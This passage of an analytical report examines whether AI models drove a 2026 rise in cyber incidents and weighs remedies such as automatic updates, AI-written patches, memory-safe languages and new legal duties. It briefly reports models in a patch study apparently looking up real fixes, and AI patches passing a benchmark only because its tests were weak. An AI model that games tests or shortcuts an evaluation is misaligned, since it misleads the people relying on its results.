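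The increase was probably real, because so many firms reported it, but its size is uncertain. The firms count different things and sell help with break-ins. Requests for help overstate the rise, because a victim turned away by one firm will call another. Some requests also come from organisations that only fear a break-in, and many had reason to worry after the PHP news. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) lists false alarms among the causes of defenders' exhaustion that month. At Rapid7, only less serious incidents increased, and the firm's Christiaan Beek described a rise that had lasted all year.

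There is better evidence for the rise than for AI's role in it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that experts blamed new models for the attacks. The timing fits, since GLM 5.3 and programs such as ARTEX had become available shortly before, and VAPOR PANDA's campaign certainly used AI. But EconoTimes points out that the reports do not show that AI explains the wider workload. As Lambert says, the Binance theft is also a poor indicator of AI's role, because hackers have been stealing from cryptocurrency companies for years.

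The survey doesn't show that slow patching caused the rise either. It counts all break-ins, including those that began with a stolen password or a phishing email. In Verizon's data for 2025, about three in ten breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. If that share held in October, missing fixes did not cause most of the extra incidents.

### Why the records lag behind the experiments

Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the times have not changed. Defenders may have handled more flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record. Other evidence from 2026 helps to choose between these explanations, and suggests that limits at other stages of an attack also matter.

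**Few attackers had the tools.** This is probably the main reason the median stayed steady over the period the records cover. The CISA series ends with flaws published in mid-July. Until then, only selected defenders had Mythos Preview, the only model that built Windows exploits in Anthropic's test. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, and Google and Mandiant's cases begin late that month. The median therefore shows only that attacks had not sped up before strong open-weight models arrived.

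In early October, more than a month after GLM 5.3's release, Lambert cited the little public sign of harm as evidence that warnings about open-weight models had been exaggerated. By 30 October he still largely held this view but admitted he was nervous about it. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and many attacks become public only much later. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that unskilled hackers would become much more dangerous over the following 12 months, which implies that most of the effect was still to come.

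**Other steps limit attacks.** The number of flaws attacked by day 31 stayed near 200 per half-year, even as the number published surged. If a shortage of usable flaws had been holding attackers back, early exploitation should have risen too. Something else must have been limiting them, such as the work of choosing victims, getting through their networks and making money from the break-in. VAPOR PANDA's agents attacked more than 200 organisations, but CrowdStrike confirmed further activity at only nine. When one of Sygnia's callers tried to pay a ransom in October, the gang replied that it was too busy and would be in touch when it had capacity.

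AI agents may soon loosen these limits because they can also do some of this work. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes widely available tools that help hackers break into company networks within hours. Collecting ransoms and laundering money will be harder to automate, so attacks may still grow more slowly than the supply of exploits.

Catalogues of exploited flaws certainly miss some attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck used decoy machines to record attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which CISA had listed. But VulnCheck's larger catalogue also shows steady early exploitation, so gaps in CISA's list cannot fully explain that pattern.

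A bigger problem is that both catalogues count flaws rather than attacks. If attackers used a flaw against ten companies last year and a thousand this year, it would still be a single entry with the same date. AI agents that attack hundreds of targets at once could cause many more break-ins without changing the time to exploit. That would fit October, when several firms saw far more incidents.

CISA's dates are also too coarse to show a change from days to hours. The measured time ends when CISA lists a flaw, which it does only once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Suppose gathering that evidence takes three days. If attacks used to begin after one day and now begin after two hours, the time to listing would fall from 4 days to about 3.1. That is well within the 2-to-5-day range of recent years, but an administrator who installs fixes overnight would no longer finish before attacks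 begin.

Vendors with security teams kept up with vulnerability reports through most of 2026, but this cannot explain why the time to exploit has not changed. Time to exploit is measured up to the first attack on anyone, and even if most companies patched within a day, attackers could still try an exploit on the rest. Faster patching would reduce the number of victims, but the October survey suggests that number rose.

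There is also no direct evidence that organisations installed fixes faster in 2026. Verizon's data end in 2025, when organisations left a larger share of urgent fixes uninstalled after four weeks than the year before. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security measures can control most of the danger from AI agents. That may be true for organisations that have those measures, but Alpine's server and the 12-year-old GitLab flaw show that even careful organisations leave gaps.

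Researchers will soon be able to use the records to study the period after GLM 5.3's release. Lbath and colleagues include a flaw only when at least 104 days have passed since its publication, so that slow attacks have time to appear. Under that rule, a complete figure for flaws published in October 2026 will not be available before mid-February 2027.

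## Evaluations of remedies: automatic updates, AI-written fixes and paid maintenance

Researchers cannot yet measure how attacks have changed since GLM 5.3's release, so people choosing defences have to rely mostly on older evidence. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 remedies and found strong evidence for only one, memory-safe programming languages. Most remedies that use language models have been measured only by vendors or on benchmarks.

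The remedies act at different stages, and some do nothing to shorten the patch gap:

| Remedy | What it shortens or reduces | Years of the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent updates | Installation delay | Before 2015 |
| Automated dependency updates | The wait for a product to adopt a library's fix | 2017 to 2020 |
| More frequent releases | Release delay | No measurement |
| Isolation and compartments | The damage an attacker can do | 2013 to 2019, with small tests in 2026 |
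| AI-written fixes | The time to write a fix or backport | 2025 and 2026 |
| Memory-safe languages | The number of new flaws | 2019 to 2025 |
| Coalitions and legal duties | The time to triage, fix and release | No measurement |

### Updates that install themselves

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues compared program versions that updated silently, without asking the user, with versions that needed the user's help. Silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, and manual ones took 41. With silent updates, the time was 107 days instead of 158 for Adobe's Flash Player, and 20 days instead of 26 for Firefox.

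Several of the programs switched to silent updates in 2012, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later years, and other things may have changed too. Chrome, which updated itself throughout the study, was the only one of the 10 programs to reach 90% of vulnerable computers for more than 90% of its groups of flaws. The study is also old, and Microsoft's Autopatch now typically offers an update to 90% of machines within a week. But automatic updates still have to reach computers that are switched off, and company administrators often disable them.

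Under the earlier exposure formula, faster attacks reduce the proportional benefit of silent updates. If an exploit appears 30 days after the fix, going from 41 days to 27 halves the average exposure, from about 36 days to 18. If it appears after half a day, exposure falls by only a third, from about 59 days to 38. Silent updates save slightly more days in the second case, but users are still exposed for more than twice as long as in the first.

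Developers can also automate updates to the libraries in their products. GitHub's Dependabot sends warnings and prepares the change that moves a project to a fixed version, so a developer only has to accept it. In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, Alfadel, Costa and colleagues (2021) examined 13,003 of these security updates in JavaScript projects. Developers accepted 65% of them, usually within a day.

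Lbath and colleagues report that 65% of the updates were accepted. Of those not accepted, 3% failed the project's tests, which is about 1% of all the updates, though the researchers summarise this as 3% breaking the build. Some accepted updates may also have caused problems later, particularly in projects with few tests.

The 65% understates how many projects got a fix. Of the updates that developers did not accept, about half had been replaced by a newer update, and 30% were for libraries that someone had already updated by hand. But the 65% also excludes 2,240 updates that were still waiting for a decision. With those included, developers had accepted 56%.

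Developers did not accept fixes for severe flaws noticeably sooner than fixes for minor ones. They may not have looked closely at what each update was for. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which developers distrusted update bots and were tired of their notifications. In *Automated Dependency Management*, a larger study of about a million proposed updates, 59.5% were accepted, and some took several months. According to *Securing Dependencies*, projects with automated tests were more likely to accept security updates. Paying someone to write tests may therefore speed up later fixes as well as catch mistakes.

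### More frequent releases

In spring 2026 Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle began fixing more flaws, releasing updates faster, or both, according to Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026). HEAL Security reports that Mozilla spread its April security fixes over four versions of Firefox. The six versions in Epoch AI's experiment came out in less than six weeks that autumn.

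If a fix is equally likely to enter the source code on any day and ships in the next release, it is delayed on average by half the time between releases. That is 14 days with releases every four weeks and 3.5 days with weekly releases. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have on average about 12 days to use it before the update shipped on the four-week schedule, and less than 2 days on the weekly schedule.

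But weekly releases did not stop GLM 5.3's attacks in that experiment. Some fixes probably also wait longer than a week because developers hold them for more testing or a larger release. Frequent releases leave less time for that testing and give companies more updates to approve. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how release frequency affects security.

Shipping the fix before publishing its source code would avoid the release delay altogether. Lbath and colleagues list this as an open problem. Shipping first would be easier for a browser maker than for PHP's developers.

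### When an update does the damage

The faster updates spread, the more machines a faulty one can reach before anyone notices. Dumitraș (2015), who worked on the study of silent updates, describes a conflict between shortening exposure to attack and avoiding updates that break systems. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but administrators had to repair many of the machines by hand. The update was a routine change to security software and fixed no vulnerability, but a faulty fix could spread the same way.

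Vendors can limit this damage by updating a few machines first. Suppose a vendor updates 1% of a million machines, waits a day, and then updates the rest. A fault that shows up at once hits 10,000 machines instead of a million, but the other 990,000 stay open to attack for an extra day. Suppose also that 5% of updates are faulty, half of the faults show up on that first day, and a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad update. The wait is then worthwhile if each waiting machine's chance of a break-in that day is below 1 in 400. For a flaw that criminals are already exploiting on a large scale, the vendor might do better to skip the wait.

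A short trial is much less useful against a malicious update, because the attacker will try to make the update look normal. The XZ backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks. Security Now!'s *Patch Tuesday à la AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 more than 400 packages in the Arch User Repository, a collection of software contributed by Arch Linux users, turned out to contain malware, including programs that steal passwords and access tokens. A stolen token may let the attacker publish malicious updates under a trusted maintainer's name, so projects that ship updates automatically also need to protect the accounts that can publish them.

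### Machines that cannot take a quick fix

No patch release schedule helps a hospital that relies on the manufacturer to update its scanner, or a factory that stops its machines for maintenance only twice a year. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice in May 2026 on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave". Lbath and colleagues cite it for the recommendation to isolate systems that nobody can patch. They grade the evidence for isolation as weak because nobody has measured how well it works.

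Isolation may still work despite that grade. The National Audit Office concluded that NHS trusts could have kept WannaCry out with well-managed firewalls, which is good evidence from one case. But isolation makes equipment less convenient to use, and staff may reconnect a scanner to get their work done.

Better evidence supports dividing up a program so that one flaw exposes less of it. Chrome's Site Isolation keeps each website in a separate process, a running program with its own memory. Lbath and colleagues report that it covers 94 bugs from 2014 to 2018 that let one website reach another's data, and that reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months. Removing unneeded code also gives attackers less to work with. In one study, researchers removed 50% to 85% of the code open to attack in Linux kernels by leaving out parts that a given machine did not use. More recently, Anthropic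 used a language model on OpenSSH, a program for remote login, to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before logging in.

The small CyberBinGym experiment comes closest to testing these remedies against an AI attacker. In it, standard protections cut the number of programs Codex succeeded against from 20 to 2. Some of that drop was probably due to chance, but such protections are cheap and already common.

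*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a test of an AI defender on two robots, a humanoid and a lawn mower. The defender contained attacks that had completely taken over the unprotected robots. Such a defender could be useful for devices that rarely get updates. But Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot security company, and two robots are not enough to show how the defender would perform in a factory, where wrongly blocking a command could stop production.

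### Fixes written by AI

Using a model to write a fix faster shortens the time before the patch gap begins, when the flaw may still be under embargo. The gap itself becomes shorter for users of older versions if a model writes the backports.

The password-manager company 1Password ran one of the largest tests of AI-written fixes. The test, reported in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), covered six recent flaws, including Copy Fail. One of the researchers explains in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that they wanted flaws less than two months old. Models may have seen the fixes for older flaws during training, which would make them look better at repair than they are. The researchers also chose severe flaws, with an average severity score above 9, and flaws whose fixes required changes in several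 places.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw. The researchers varied the instructions, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the right fix. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. TechRadar's *Shock horror* gives the breakdown of the defective patches:

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
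| Fixed the flaw and did no other harm | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. The share of clean patches was 31% with only correct information and 15% with wrong information. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the faulty code without repairing the code. For one flaw, both models often filtered suspicious characters out of users' input instead of replacing the unsafe component that processed it.

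These percentages are less precise than they look. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, cites serious weaknesses that the researchers had recorded in their own paper. The two tested models also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. Kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail contained a small error, which they corrected in the next change. The models repeated that error in 248 patches and, when grading, caught it in 24 of them. If all 248 count as new flaws, the share of patches that added a flaw rises from about 4.5% to about 8%.

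The study also has no human comparison. Li and Paxson found that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete, but that figure comes from ordinary fixes that projects had already accepted, so it is not a fair benchmark for first attempts at six difficult flaws.

1Password revised the study in October and November. The August version was headlined "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review", while the revised version is about how the quality of information affects repairs of complex, new flaws. 1Password now says that its cost limits and default tool settings may have worsened the models' performance, though the main percentages have not changed. The revised, narrower claim fits the evidence better, because six hard cases can't show how often AI fails on ordinary flaws.

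Results from real projects look much better. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. Lbath and colleagues also report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet and every kernel backport submitted by PortGPT, an AI agent. OpenAI says 0.53% of fixes from its Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, had to be withdrawn.

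Both sets of results can be right, because 1Password counted nearly every attempt, while maintainers see only the patches that people choose to send. Suppose 26% of attempted patches are sound, and a check lets through 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the defective ones. About 76% of the patches that pass will be sound. If the check lets through only 1% of the defective ones, the share rises to about 97%. The same model could therefore waste maintainers' time or help them greatly, depending on the check.

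Good checks for AI-written patches are hard to build because a patch can pass a project's tests and still leave the flaw open. The tests mostly cover what the program is supposed to do. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an analysis of a popular programming benchmark in which 31% of the AI patches that passed did so because the tests were weak. Lbath and colleagues report that, in another benchmark, an AI judge agreed with careful human reviewers on 85% of fixes for published vulnerabilities. This makes the judge useful for sorting patches but too unreliable to approve them without human review.

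Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, tested an older model, Llama 3.3, on more than 20,000 programming problems. The model introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did. Newer models are much stronger, but the researchers' advice to put AI patches through the usual security review still fits 1Password's results.

That review costs far more than generating the patches. Each attempt in 1Password's tests cost $2 to $3, and one clean fix took four attempts on average, for a total of about $10. Reviewing those four patches would cost about $140, assuming half an hour each and the hourly rate in the earlier Contrast Security example. Half an hour is probably too little for flaws this complicated.

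Backporting may be the best immediate use of AI repair. Because a fix already exists, the model has less to work out and the reviewer can compare the backport with the original. Small teams also tend to skip this work, as Nisimi's missing backports show. PortGPT's results are encouraging, though they come from one agent and one project.

### Fewer flaws to fix

The most reliable way to avoid late patching is to have fewer flaws to patch. In older programming languages such as C, programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and a small mistake can let an attacker read or change data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically.

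Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, and memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Most of that fall probably reflects fewer memory-safety bugs rather than more bugs of other kinds. If the number of memory-safety bugs had stayed the same, the number of other bugs would have had to grow almost thirteenfold. If the number of other bugs had stayed the same, memory-safety bugs would have fallen by more than 90%.

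This evidence predates the strongest AI attackers, but it depends less than most on how fast attackers work, because they cannot exploit a bug that does not exist. Memory-safe languages do not prevent every disastrous flaw, however. Log4j and Struts both had one, and both are written in Java, which is memory-safe. The Android result also comes mostly from new code, while the severe flaws found in 2026 were often more than ten years old. Rewriting old code is slow. According to Lbath and colleagues, language models have so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines.

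Mathematical proof may help with code that nobody can afford to rewrite. Anthropic reported that its models had proved that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries would not crash on inputs up to a fixed size. An attacker might still get in through parts of the libraries that the proofs did not cover.

Software makers can also use AI to find and fix flaws in old code before attackers find them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to its Mythos Preview model. The study compared 13 large American firms in the programme with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

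The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. Mosk found no change in the number of flaws exploited, so the lower share is not evidence that attacks fell. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. The result is still reassuring, because disclosures more than doubled, which could have given attackers more flaws to exploit.

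Mosk did not observe whether users installed the extra fixes. The firms in the programme were also not typical, since they are among the world's largest software companies. His comparison with other large firms outside China ends in May 2026, before attackers had strong open-weight models.

After the programme launched, outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. When large firms scan their own software well, outside researchers may move on to vendors with less capacity to handle reports.

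### Paying for maintenance, and requiring it

By August 2026, the team behind OpenSSL was getting about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Companies responded with a series of new initiatives, most of which aim to produce fixes as well as find flaws:

| Initiative | Founder | Announced in 2026 |
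|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard | Mid-June |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | The Linux Foundation's forum for the financial industry | June |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | End of June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July |

Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, 400 times the grants that AI companies gave the Linux Foundation in March. The sums are not directly comparable, because Lightwell is meant to protect the software versions that Red Hat's business customers use. A fix written for those customers helps other users only if it also reaches the open-source project's own releases, in a form its maintainers can check.

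Banks told Chainguard that they had used AI models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". Varian's model predicts this gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A coalition can reduce it by letting many companies share the cost of a few specialists. But members still benefit if others pay, and a coalition may neglect obscure libraries that its members don't know they use.

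Nobody has yet shown that these initiatives shorten any delay. None of the five appears among the programmes whose fix rates Lbath and colleagues collected in November. They advise funders to pay for review, patches and backports before paying for more discoveries. This advice fits the experience of curl and OpenSSL, but it is a deduction that nobody has tested. A coalition could test it by randomly choosing which of several similar projects to help first and comparing how long their reports stay open.

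Security Now! reported in June that CISA had introduced new patching requirements in response to AI-driven attacks. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to receive vulnerability reports and coordinate fixes for open-source software and critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse could spare maintainers duplicate reports if it compared reports before passing them on. If it only forwarded them, it would just add another party that knew about unfixed flaws.

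The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by making security a legal duty for companies that sell software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess risks, list the components in their products, and fix flaws without delay throughout a declared support period.

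Manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component will also have to report it to its maintainers and share any fix of their own. This is close to the arrangement Varian's model implies, but manufacturers could meet much of the duty by fixing their own copies and sending maintainers yet more reports.

The law places fewer duties on open source itself. Volunteers who do not sell their software do not count as manufacturers. Foundations and similar bodies that give long-term support to commercially used projects count as "stewards". They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report actively exploited flaws in software they help to develop, but authorities cannot fine them for failing to comply. These lighter rules avoid driving volunteers away, but they also leave a library with one unpaid maintainer without new help unless a manufacturer chooses to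 provide it.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has already undermined the Act. A product must have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, but an AI agent may find one a week later, so the assessment soon goes out of date. He accepts that the law can still work when there are more flaws, because it lets manufacturers deal with the most dangerous ones first, but he thinks it fails when attacks arrive sooner than any manufacturer can ship an update.

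He is right that a one-time assessment becomes outdated faster when flaws are easier to find. But manufacturers must keep fixing flaws after the sale, so the law remains relevant when new ones are found. Devices whose owners cannot install a fix when it arrives are a harder problem. The Act can require a manufacturer to supply an update for a factory robot, but the factory still has to stop the robot to install it.
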